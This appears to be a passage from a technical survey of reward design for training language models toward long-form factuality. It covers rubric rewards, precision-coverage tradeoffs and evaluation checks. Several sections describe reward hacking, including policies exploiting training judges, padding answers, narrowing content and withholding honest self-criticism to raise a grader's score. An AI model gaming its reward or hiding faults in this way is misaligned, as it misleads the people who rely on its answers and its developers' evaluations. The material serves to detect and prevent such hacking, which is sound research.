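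Measuring coverage takes the most work, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that most research on long answers has measured precision instead. An easier alternative is to ask a judge whether the answer addresses the request at all. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues did this in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) because short, evasive answers could otherwise score well. In one of their examples, the model was asked why a company's revenue had fallen and answered that the company had faced challenges. Counting such answers as wrong lowered scores by 1 to 5 per cent and swapped the top two models in the ranking.

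That check catches only the worst cases, since an answer fails only if all three judges reject it. The judges were also unreliable. On 450 test answers, their macro-F1 (the average of the F-scores for acceptable and unacceptable answers) was between 55 and 61 out of 100, and tossing a coin would give just under 50. Showing the judges the source document made their results worse. The rent-only summary might well pass such a check, because it addresses part of the tenant's request.

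Checking one point at a time works better than scoring the whole text at once. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared ways of finding omissions in clinical notes when no complete version is available for comparison. The best judge that scored the whole note flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of complete ones, which is little better than chance. Another method listed the facts in the consultation transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. It flagged 24.6 per cent of notes with an omission and only 2.7 per cent of complete ones. Combining the same two steps in a single prompt flagged 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.2 per cent of complete ones.

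Both methods still missed most omissions. This may matter less when developers compare two models, because they need the average change over hundreds of answers and can tolerate errors on single ones. The errors are still a problem if they depend on an answer's style. Both methods had trouble when a note still mentioned the deleted fact in another section, so they could treat long, repetitive answers differently from short ones.

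The list of needed points can itself have gaps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to write complete sets of acceptable answers and to review sets with planted errors. The models detected a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. The tasks involved word lists and tests for computer code, so the ratio may differ for rubrics. Still, asking a second model to review a finished list is probably a weak safeguard. Merging lists that two models wrote independently, as Wang and colleagues did, can fill gaps in either list. For a document as short as a rental contract, a person can write the list. Developers should finish the list before they see any answers from the trained model.

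They should also write down what makes a point important. In the clinical study, two models without written criteria barely agreed on importance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A different pair with written criteria reached 0.66.

Win rate needs an independent judge because the policy may have learned to exploit flaws in the judge used for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescored answers with a panel of three models from different companies and gave credit for a rubric item only if all three agreed that the answer met it. If the training score rises much faster than the panel's score, the policy has probably exploited the training judge. But the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so this comparison can't detect when an answer omits a necessary point that the rubrics don't include.

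Random variation can be as large as the effect being measured. The reproduction study scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts and got F-scores 1.5 points apart. FactAlign's measured gain in a separate test was 2.7 points. Scoring the original model twice gives developers a rough idea of how large a change must be to mean anything.

### Reading the results together

The table below shows which way each measure should move. The entries follow from the definitions, and real cases will be less tidy.

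| Pattern | Precision | Supported claims | Coverage | Filler | Refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Up | Down | Down | Steady or down | Steady | Usually down |
| Padding | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Depends on the judge |
| Off-topic filler | Up | Up | Steady or down | Up | Steady | Down |
| More refusals | Up on attempted questions | Down | Down | Down | Up | Usually down |
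| Guessing | Down | Up | Up | Steady or up | Down | Depends on the judge |
| Real improvement | Up | Steady or up | Steady or up | Steady or down | Steady | Steady or up |

Padding barely changes the values in these columns, so developers should also record the number of words per distinct supported claim. If they count duplicate claims, padding can look like extra detail.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, the truth-only Qwen3-4B model fits the narrowing pattern on questions about a supplied document, and the rubric-only model is closer to guessing.

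When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, the trained model's win rate against its starting version was 43.5 per cent. Adding a reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9 per cent. The model had added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. Someone measuring only precision and detail would have concluded that the model had improved.

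FactAlign's released model comes closest to real improvement. Its developers' trained version and its starting model answered the same 190 prompts, with these results per answer:

| | Starting model | FactAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Supported | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Not supported | 14.7 | 12.0 |

The answers stayed the same size, with supported claims replacing some unsupported ones. But the test didn't measure coverage or win rate, so it can't rule out that some of the new claims are filler.

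When a model starts refusing more often, the reader loses little if the new refusals are to questions it used to get wrong. Developers can check this by looking up how the original model answered the prompts that the new one refuses.

Averages can also mix several patterns, as they did for the truth-only Qwen3-4B, so separate figures for each type of prompt are more useful than one overall average.

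### Checks before training

Developers can check for some of these problems before training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-n selection, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Increasing n yields higher-scoring answers without changing the model's weights. If the selected answers cover fewer needed points as n grows, training on that reward will probably reduce coverage too.

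The check needs four steps:

1. Write lists of needed points for a few hundred prompts.
2. Sample 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and score them with the planned reward.
3. For n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, draw n of these answers at random and keep the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random.
4. Plot coverage, supported claims and refusals against n.

This use of best-of-n extends existing work, which has measured overall quality or cheating instead of coverage. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) drew 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, ranked them with imperfect reward models, and measured their quality with another model treated as the ground truth. In some cases quality rose with n and then fell, and in others it fell from the start. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment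 in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and quality fell once n exceeded 16. A test that stops at 4 or 8 could therefore miss the decline.

Selection can also bring out faults outside language tasks. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as n increased, selection increasingly favored robot actions with overoptimistic scores. But *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found cheating in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts at computer tasks, with no significant increase under selection.

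The check can miss dropped content when the reward is all-or-nothing. If a model mentions only the rent in one of every hundred summaries of the tenant's contract and attempts all six points in the rest, about 94 per cent of the summaries that pass are complete and correct. Selection therefore raises average coverage from 0.77 to about 0.95, but training on the same reward could leave the policy writing mostly rent-only summaries.

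Selection can find a correct long answer that the model has already written, but training has to make such answers more likely. Developers should therefore also group the sampled answers by how many needed points they attempt, and compare the average reward of each group. In the contract example, rent-only summaries average 0.98 and six-point ones average 0.16, which shows the danger that training will favor summaries that leave points out. Selection is less likely to miss this problem when the score is graded, such as an entailment classifier's probability, because a graded score can rank a short correct summary above a long correct one.

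Another check is to use the reward to improve a model's instructions instead of its weights, so that developers can read the best instructions and see what the reward encourages. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) did this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. One model attempts a batch of tasks, and a stronger model reads the attempts and their scores and rewrites the instructions. The process keeps new versions that raise the score.

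One of their tasks is close to specificity gaming. The model had to connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, and list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. An automatic grader read the whole reply, so honest criticism could lower the score. When optimised instructions led the model to hold back this criticism, they often told it to do so explicitly. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning.

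Reinforcement learning took 20 to 160 times as many attempts as this method. With a reward for truth alone, the method might produce instructions such as "state only what you are sure of", but Biddulph and Carroll didn't test a factuality reward. The stronger models were also reluctant to suggest exploits until the researchers asked for them. The instructions may not mention a fault that the starting model already has. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever its instructions were, so the optimiser had nothing to add.

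Neither check predicts how soon a shortcut will take over. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that does this for cheating on coding tasks. They fitted it to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted when cheating would reach half of all answers in a model with 4 billion. The typical error was 11 per cent, smaller than when they estimated the same point from five real runs of the larger model. The simulator relies on a detector that labels every training answer as correct, cheating or other, so a version for omission would need a coverage check that needs little enough compute to run on every answer.

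## Rewards with added terms for detail, relevance and length

A reward that uses a list of needed points requires someone to write a list for every training question. Many developers instead add general terms to a factuality reward, such as a bonus for making more supported claims, beating another answer or reaching a certain length. They can apply the same terms to a rental contract and a biography without specifying what either should contain.

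### A bonus for detail and a comparison with another answer

Several later studies copy or compare against the reward that Chen and colleagues designed. For an answer with T claims, of which S have support, the reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μW

The fraction is smoothed precision. The logarithm (taken here as natural) is a bonus for detail, to which each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the two bonuses count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

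The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it was before Chen and colleagues trained it. It is prompted to answer the question and then choose between its own answer and the policy's. W is therefore a rough measure of whether training has made the answers less helpful.

Checking claims during training also had to become much faster, because the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, search and checking steps in parallel.

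They trained the model with different weights and averaged the results over six test sets. GPT-4o judged the win rates against the original model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
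| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, light detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, heavy detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The reward that combined precision and detail gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Replacing the detail bonus with the relevance term lowered precision by 6 points and the number of supported claims by 9, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers more than half the time. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so their headline results come from a reward without a detail bonus.

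The answer about Leon Wildes, which named his profession and then turned to immigration law, shows why the relevance term is needed and how weak it is. An answer with one correct claim about Wildes scores 0.5 on smoothed precision. Adding twenty correct claims about immigration law raises that to 0.95, while losing the comparison lowers the reward by only 0.1.

The detail bonus lowers the bar for adding a claim from S/(T + 1) to that figure divided by

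1 + λ(T + 2) ln((S + 2)/(S + 1))

For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the bar is 0.73 without the bonus, 0.72 with λ at 0.01 and 0.65 with λ at 0.1. These values fit the last row of the table, where the model wrote many more claims, both supported and unsupported. They don't fit the run with precision and a light detail bonus, where supported claims rose by a quarter although the bar hardly moved. Some of that rise may come from the true but general statements the model added. Chance may also have contributed, since these appear to be single runs.

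In the rental contract example, smoothed precision favours stopping after four points, before the notice period and the fee. When λ is 0.1, adding the notice period still lowers the expected reward by about 0.01, while adding the page count raises it by about 0.06. λ would have to exceed roughly 0.18 for the notice period to raise the reward, and 0.6 for the fee to raise it.

More supported claims did not reliably mean better answers in the main model either. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the number of supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2, but the win rate was only 47.1 per cent. On LongFact, the number barely changed, from 36.8 to 37.2, and the win rate was 65.2 per cent.

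One published example, an answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, shows both effects. The original model invented an 1839 riot and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left these out and added the hospital's address. But it gave the address and the founding year twice, and it noted that the hospital, like many others, had responded to COVID-19. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, citing the cost of about $4 per answer, and they did not measure coverage.

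### Why rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers

Chen and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Yet in their own precision-only run, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Total claims fell from about 46 to 40, but only because the model made fewer unsupported claims.

The 1 added to the denominator is part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning began from a fine-tuned model whose average answer had about 17 supported claims out of roughly 30. On plain precision, such an answer scores 0.57, while a single certain claim scores 1. With the 1 added, the long answer scores 0.55 and the single claim 0.5.

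The low starting precision probably mattered more than the smoothing, since almost any safe statement was more reliable than the average claim. Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because an answer with five certain claims still scores 0.83. Adding a claim of average reliability to the 30-claim answer raises its smoothed score by only about 0.0006. Adding a general statement that is 95 per cent likely to be right raises it by about 0.0125, and would raise plain precision by nearly as much.

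Detail fell by a quarter in the supervised stage, which had no such protection because the researchers apparently chose its training answers by precision alone. The prompt used to generate those answers included two worked examples, which may also have influenced their length.

Answers did collapse in another experiment, where the reward was simply the share of sentences that the supplied passages supported. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from the passages. On one test set, the share of supported sentences rose from 87 to 99 per cent, while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the proportion containing the right short answer fell from 45 to 28 per cent. The proportion of text copied from the passages nearly doubled, because a copied sentence almost always has support.

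Pham and colleagues' experiment isn't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues'. Its reward had no extra 1, but the run also had no KL penalty, and the model started with a much higher share of supported sentences. A new sentence had to be more than 87 per cent reliable to raise the score, so the model could safely add few sentences. When Pham and colleagues added a KL penalty, answers averaged 60 words, but refusals rose from 6 to 15 per cent.

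Nobody has yet reproduced the gains from the full recipe. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a run with about a tenth of the original optimisation did not recover them, and adding the relevance term made no measurable difference. The judge preferred the trained model's answer about a third of the time, so the term added only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. Because the run was so short, it is weak evidence against the method. As in the original work, detail was lost mainly in the supervised stage, where supported claims in biographies fell from 12.0 to 10.3. They were at 10.1 after reinforcement learning.

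### Controls on length

In preference training, developers can control length when they choose the pairs. For DPO, Chen and colleagues chose pairs whose lengths were within 10 per cent of each other and whose precision differed by more than 10 points. About 3,700 of some 4,000 prompts had a suitable pair.

Training with DPO on these pairs raised the fine-tuned model's precision from 55.9 to 67.8 and its supported claims from 17.5 to 25.7, so the answers did not lose detail. But the win rate fell from 51.0 to 37.8, almost as low as in the run that rewarded precision and detail without relevance. Two answers of equal length can differ in how well they address the question, and the selection rule did not check for that. Filler is a likely cause of the drop, but this is unconfirmed because the researchers didn't examine what the judge disliked.

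Matching pairs on one feature may not keep that feature constant. Pham and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs in which both answers copied about equally from the passages. The model's copying still rose from 39 to 45 per cent of its text, compared with a rise to 53 per cent with unmatched pairs. Similarly, a length limit might not stop a model's answers from getting shorter if the preferred answers were usually a few per cent shorter.

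In reinforcement learning, the simplest control is a minimum length. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave a fixed reward of −0.2 to answers too short to judge. This control does not reward the policy for any length beyond the minimum.

A flat bonus for passing a minimum has the same weakness. *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), which presents a method for training models on spatial puzzles, warns that such a bonus can make the length of a model's reasoning cluster just above the minimum. Its method gives no bonus below a lower limit, then increases the bonus gradually up to a second limit. The method applies to the model's reasoning rather than its final answer, but the same calculation would work for a summary. Either bonus would reward filler, because if the minimum were 40 words, the tenant's model could reach it by stating the rent and adding the page count, the clause numbers and the signatures.

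### Three remedies for short answers

The three incentives for detail that Wang and colleagues tried in 2025, alongside an all-or-nothing factuality reward, worked as follows.

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Density penalty | A judge takes off 0.2 for a bare answer, 0.1 for one with some extra information and nothing for a comprehensive one | Claims per answer still fell by one third to two thirds |
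| Win bonus | The answer earns 1 extra point if a judge finds it more informative than the original model's, ignoring accuracy | The number of claims did not recover |
| Claim ratio | The score is the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to 1 | The number of claims recovered, but accuracy was the lowest of the three |

The density penalty was probably too small. A comprehensive answer earns a higher reward on average than a bare one only if its chance of being error-free is less than 20 percentage points lower, and long answers rarely come that close. Refusals may have scored even higher on average. In evaluation, an answer with no claims counted as fully correct. If training treated refusals the same way, each would have earned at least 0.8. The trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30 per cent of biography requests and MiMo-7B about 20 per cent. Some of those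 refusals may have been appropriate, since both models got most of their claims about people wrong before training.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the win bonus failed because the original answers contained so many false claims that the judge kept preferring the shorter ones despite its instructions. GRPO would make this worse, because if every answer in a group wins, subtracting the group's average cancels the bonus. The relevance term in Chen and colleagues' reward may have worked better because the comparisons were closer.

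The claim ratio counts all claims, true or false, and its target is the original model's total. For biographies, MiMo-7B would have to write about 20 claims to earn the full bonus, but only about four of its original 20 were correct, so a loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Counting only correct claims in both answers would avoid this, but filler would still earn full credit.

### Scoring claims and sentences one at a time

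Subtracting a fixed amount for every claim needs no comparison with the original model. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) use a reward that adds 1 − ε for each true claim and subtracts ε for each false one. As with a fixed penalty for false claims, the threshold for adding a claim is constant. Here, a claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being true is above ε. They set ε at 0.6, which puts the tenant's notice period exactly at the threshold and the fee below it. When ε was 1, so that a true claim added nothing and a false one subtracted a point, they found that recall fell.

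Their reward uses a threshold instead of a bonus to discourage filler. The reward is −1 if a judge rates the relevance of the whole output below the threshold, or if the claims are too vague to verify or don't match the model's reasoning. This is stricter than subtracting 0.1, but above the threshold a confident filler claim still earns as much as a confident necessary one.

Liu and Wang found that accuracy rose while recall, measured against lists of reference claims, stayed close to the original model's. Their training had other stages, so the reward alone may not explain these results. They report 90.2 per cent accuracy on LongFact and Chen and colleagues report 79.4, but the two groups measured accuracy differently. Before training, the same Llama model scored 74.5 per cent on Liu and Wang's measurement and 60.0 on that of Chen and colleagues.

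Pham and colleagues score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Less than half of it comes from word-for-word matches with the passages, counting matches of five words or more.
- The question alone doesn't already support it, which excludes empty sentences such as "The song was released".
- The passages support it, with more credit the surer the checker is.

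Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers sampled for the same question. In ordinary GRPO, every sentence shares its answer's score, so dropping a doubtful sentence benefits all the others. Here, a sentence's score depends on its own credit and the group's average, and shortening the answer doesn't benefit the remaining sentences.

Across four models and five test sets, this method increased the number of supported sentences in the model's own words by a median of 46 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B's answers grew from 97 words to 109, and its refusals fell from 5 per cent to almost zero. With the ordinary reward and a KL penalty, its answers shrank to 83 words and its refusals rose to 23 per cent. The drawback of fewer refusals is that the model also answers questions when the passages don't contain enough information.

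The method could still discourage important points that are hard to verify. A sentence receives a credit of 0.26 if the checker assigns it a 60 per cent probability of having support, and 0.85 if the probability is 90 per cent. If the average credit in the group is 0.5, training makes the 60 per cent sentence less likely, even if the reader needs it. A contract summary may also need exact wording, which the copying test penalises.

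### Swapping one true claim for another

General terms can rule out particular shortcuts. For example, a one-claim answer can't score above 0.5 under smoothed precision. But these terms can't guarantee that a longer answer makes the needed claims. If the tenant's model replaces the last of its five points, the notice period, with the page count, the number of claims stays the same and the length hardly changes. Expected precision rises because the page count is more likely to be correct. The detail bonus and the score with a fixed penalty per claim rise too.

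Only a judge of relevance could penalize the swap. In Chen and colleagues' reward, the swap raises smoothed precision by 0.065. With μ at 0.1, the swap would have to lower the chance of winning the comparison by 65 percentage points to cancel that gain. A larger μ would help if the judge detected that the notice period was missing, but judges given a whole text often miss omissions. The mixed results that Wang and colleagues got from general bonuses in 2026 are consistent with this.

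Pham and colleagues measured how much of a reference answer the models covered, which comes closer to measuring needed content than counting claims does. Their sentence-level reward raised average coverage only from 45.0 to 46.8 per cent, despite the large increase in supported sentences. Some of those sentences had replaced copied ones that already gave the same information. The other fixes lowered coverage, to 42.0 per cent with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty and to 31.4 per cent with a penalty for copying.

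## Rewards that name the content an answer must have

If a rubric for summaries of the rental contract lists the notice period, a summary that gives the page count instead loses points. But a policy rewarded only for covering the listed items tends to write far too much.

### Writing and scoring a rubric

According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a rubric should draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality and give more weight to the criteria that matter most. A grader should also be able to check each criterion on its own, without outside knowledge. The criterion "States that the notice period is three months" meets this last requirement, but "States the correct notice period" does not, because the grader would have to look in the contract.

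A rubric for the rental contract could look like this, with weights that reflect what a tenant stands to lose.

| Criterion: the summary states that | Weight |
|---|---|
| the rent is 900 euros a month | 3 |
| the contract starts on 1 March | 2 |
| the deposit is 1,800 euros | 3 |
| the landlord handles repairs | 2 |
| the notice period is three months | 5 |
| leaving early costs one month's rent | 5 |

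A grader, usually another language model, reads the summary and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). The rent-only summary gets 3/20, or 0.15. A summary with the four safest points gets 0.50, but would get 0.67 if all criteria had equal weight.

The weights also change which points are worth attempting. The model has a 60 per cent chance of getting the notice period right, so attempting it adds 0.15 to the expected reward. The rent adds slightly less, although the model is almost certain to get it right, and the page count adds nothing.

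Small differences in wording can defeat a reward that names required content. The grading instructions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues, give credit only if an answer meets every part of a criterion, except that one example is enough when the criterion lists examples after a phrase like "such as" or "including". A summary could therefore meet "explains how to leave, including the notice period and the fee" without mentioning the fee. Using separate criteria for the notice period and the fee avoids the problem.

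It is less clear how finely developers need to tune the weights. *RUBAS* (2026), which presents a method for training AI agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge model chose for each task with one fixed set. The fixed set gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point. But those weights applied to broad dimensions of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about how to weight a fee against a start date.

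Rubrics can also contain negative criteria, for faults that an answer should avoid. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, an answer earns the weight of a negative criterion by not having the fault. Suppose the developers add "states a term of the contract wrongly" with a weight of 5, bringing the total weight to 25. A blank answer now gets 0.20, because it doesn't state any term wrongly.

The new criterion discourages guessing less than it seems to. A guess at the fee is right 40 per cent of the time and then gains 0.20, so it adds 0.08 on average. A wrong guess loses 0.20 only if the first five points are all correct, because the summary can fail this criterion only once. They are all correct about 40 per cent of the time, so the average loss is only about 0.05. Once an answer contains one error, adding more doesn't lower its score further.

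### When coverage is the whole reward

The opposite fault appears in a study of chemistry questions, where the needed content is an exact list of software calls. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer these questions with software tools. For example, one call looks up a compound's identifier, and the next uses it to find the compound's molecular weight. Each question came with a correct chain of calls, 3.15 on average. One reward measured only the share of these calls that the model made. Another was an F-score, which also fell when the model made extra calls.

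| Reward | Calls per question | Recall | Precision | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 18.33 | 98.3% | 19.7% | 97% |
| F-score | 3.06 | 90.0% | 94.3% | 0% |

With the recall reward, the policy made almost every needed call by making a great many calls, half of which repeated a tool it had already used. It nearly always ran out of turns before answering. Switching to the F-score fixed this but lowered recall by eight points, to four points above the untrained model's. Two other versions of the F-score also kept the number of calls within 0.1 of the number needed.

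Exact lists can be too strict, however. When Dariani and colleagues also rewarded the model for repeating the tools' results word for word, training became less stable. The model reported 92 per cent of the numerical results to within 1 per cent, but only 57 per cent matched exactly.

The grader can also make mistakes with ordinary text. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three better models checked the criteria that the trained model had newly learned to satisfy.

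In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria at first and 65 per cent by the end. The grader's mistakes were of three kinds, in roughly equal shares:

- It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.
- It credited something that the answer implied but did not state.
- It accepted a related point, or a mention of the topic, in place of the specific point.

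The last kind rewards vagueness, because a policy could cover the whole rubric without giving the tenant a single figure.

The weak grader's score kept rising until the end of training, although the panel's score had peaked about halfway through. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect this without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

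With the stronger grader, the panel rejected only 15 to 21 per cent of newly credited medical criteria, and the share did not grow. But the answers still seem to have got worse. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The judges without the rubric rated each model's answers from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained on coverage |
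|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

A likely explanation is that criteria for what an answer should contain carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for what it should avoid carried 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

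The policy also learned the easier criteria first. Its score on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose from 26 to 60 per cent. Such advice fits almost any medical answer. On criteria for specific facts, which carried about half the total weight, the policy's score rose only from 21 to 34 per cent.

The size of the decline is uncertain. The judges without the rubric had instructions to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which may have biased the results against the trained model. The researchers also ran each training setup only once, and they describe the link between the rubrics' content and the decline as a correlation.

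### How FORK measures precision against a rubric

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu and colleagues propose a reward called FORK, which keeps the coverage score and adds a precision score based on the same rubric. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, dropping greetings, headings and transitions.
2. For each criterion that the answer meets, the grader marks the units that supply the required content. Each criterion has one credit, which these units share equally. A unit can collect credit from several criteria.
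3. The grader sets a threshold for the answer. Units with at least that much credit count as necessary, except for later units that repeat an earlier one.
4. In a separate step, the grader checks whether each unit is factually correct. One wrong claim makes the whole unit wrong.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall is the usual weighted coverage of the rubric.

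The reward is an F-score of precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β at 1, the two count equally, and a larger β favours recall.

Suppose the tenant's summary gives the six points in six correct sentences and adds a seventh that states the page count. The first six sentences get full credit and the seventh gets none. Precision is 6/7, recall is 1 and the F-score is 0.92. Deleting the page count raises the score to 1. If the seventh sentence repeated the notice period instead, the grader would count it as a duplicate, and the two sentences about the notice period would get half a credit each.

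The threshold has to vary because some criteria need several sentences. If a criterion asks for five symptoms and the answer describes each in its own sentence, each sentence gets only a fifth of the credit. A fixed threshold of one half would classify all five sentences as filler.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with FORK and with several alternatives. The results below are for RubricHub's medical test questions. Recall, precision and win rate are percentages, and length is in characters. The win rate is against the untrained model.

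| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage, two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Coverage, heavier negative criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

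The paper's abstract describes a rise in win rate from 10.6 to 68.0 per cent compared with the original coverage reward, but 10.6 per cent is the win rate of OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. The original coverage reward won 3.1 per cent of comparisons.

FORK lost about a quarter of the recall that the coverage reward had gained, but its answers were less than half as long. In one example, the extra length under the coverage reward came from repetition. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained on coverage answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and started again, several times. It recommended the same three antihistamines in four places before its answer broke off mid-sentence.

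The two general criteria in the third row required every part of the answer to be necessary and correct, but they hardly changed the answers' length. This is probably because an answer of several thousand characters almost always fails both criteria somewhere, and further failures don't lower its score. FORK applies the same two requirements to each sentence, so every unnecessary sentence lowers the score a little more.

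For the "overall preference" reward, a judge compared each answer with the untrained model's, considering coverage, correctness and necessity. This reward produced nearly the same win rate as FORK but five points lower recall, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have missed most of the difference.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main test used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favour short, accurate answers. With a different set, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8 per cent, and the win rate of a variant with other precision criteria rose from 20.7 to 88.6 per cent. The second test didn't include the coverage reward, so that reward's 3.1 per cent may partly reflect the first set of instructions. The length figures don't depend on the judge's instructions.

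FORK's gain over the untrained model came mainly from completeness and safety, not accuracy. On the scale from 1 to 7, its answers scored 5.73 for completeness, up from 4.83 before training, and 6.06 for safety, up from 5.46. Factual correctness was 4.81, down from 4.90. FORK therefore mostly prevented the loss of accuracy that coverage training causes.

### Testing the necessity labels by deleting sentences

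A sentence's necessity is harder to grade than its correctness. When Ryu and colleagues asked their training grader for both verdicts directly, its correlation with the majority verdict of three stronger models was 0.53 for necessity and 0.70 for correctness, so they derived necessity from rubric credits instead.

To test the labels, they took 40 answers by the untrained model, containing 723 units in total, and deleted units step by step, starting with those labelled unnecessary. If the labels are right, deleting these units shouldn't lower rubric coverage. Coverage barely fell until 40 per cent of all units were gone. When the labels came from simply asking the grader, coverage fell steadily from the start.

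The credit method had labelled 51 per cent of the units unnecessary, so its last labels were less reliable than the rest. Developers could run the same test, which needs no training run, on any scorer meant to detect filler. But the test measures the loss only against the rubric, so deleting a sentence that the reader needs doesn't lower the score if the rubric omits its content.

### Averages, F-scores, gates and sums

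Developers still have to combine coverage and precision into one number. *Focal Reward* (2026) treats a similar choice, how to combine the scores for separate criteria, as its own problem even when the rubric and grader stay the same. The next table compares three ways of combining precision and recall for the rental contract, using the weights from the rubric above and one sentence per claim. The gated score is the F-score with any value below 0.6 set to zero.

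| Summary | Recall | Precision | Average | F-score | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent only | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Four safest points | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Four safest points, two filler claims | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0 |
| All six points, deposit wrong | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All six points, each stated twice | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
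| All six points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average gives the rent-only summary 0.58, because perfect precision makes up for almost no coverage. The F-score gives it 0.26.

Ryu and colleagues found the same weakness in training. When the reward was a simple average of precision and recall instead of the F-score, recall was 6.3 points lower (26.2 per cent against 32.5) and precision was 2.1 points higher (55.3 per cent against 53.2).

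This is because an average always counts a point of precision and a point of recall equally, while an F-score counts a point of recall β²(P/R)² times as much as a point of precision. With β at 1, whichever score is lower therefore matters more. At the untrained model's precision of 46.6 and recall of 22.6, a point of recall counts about four times as much.

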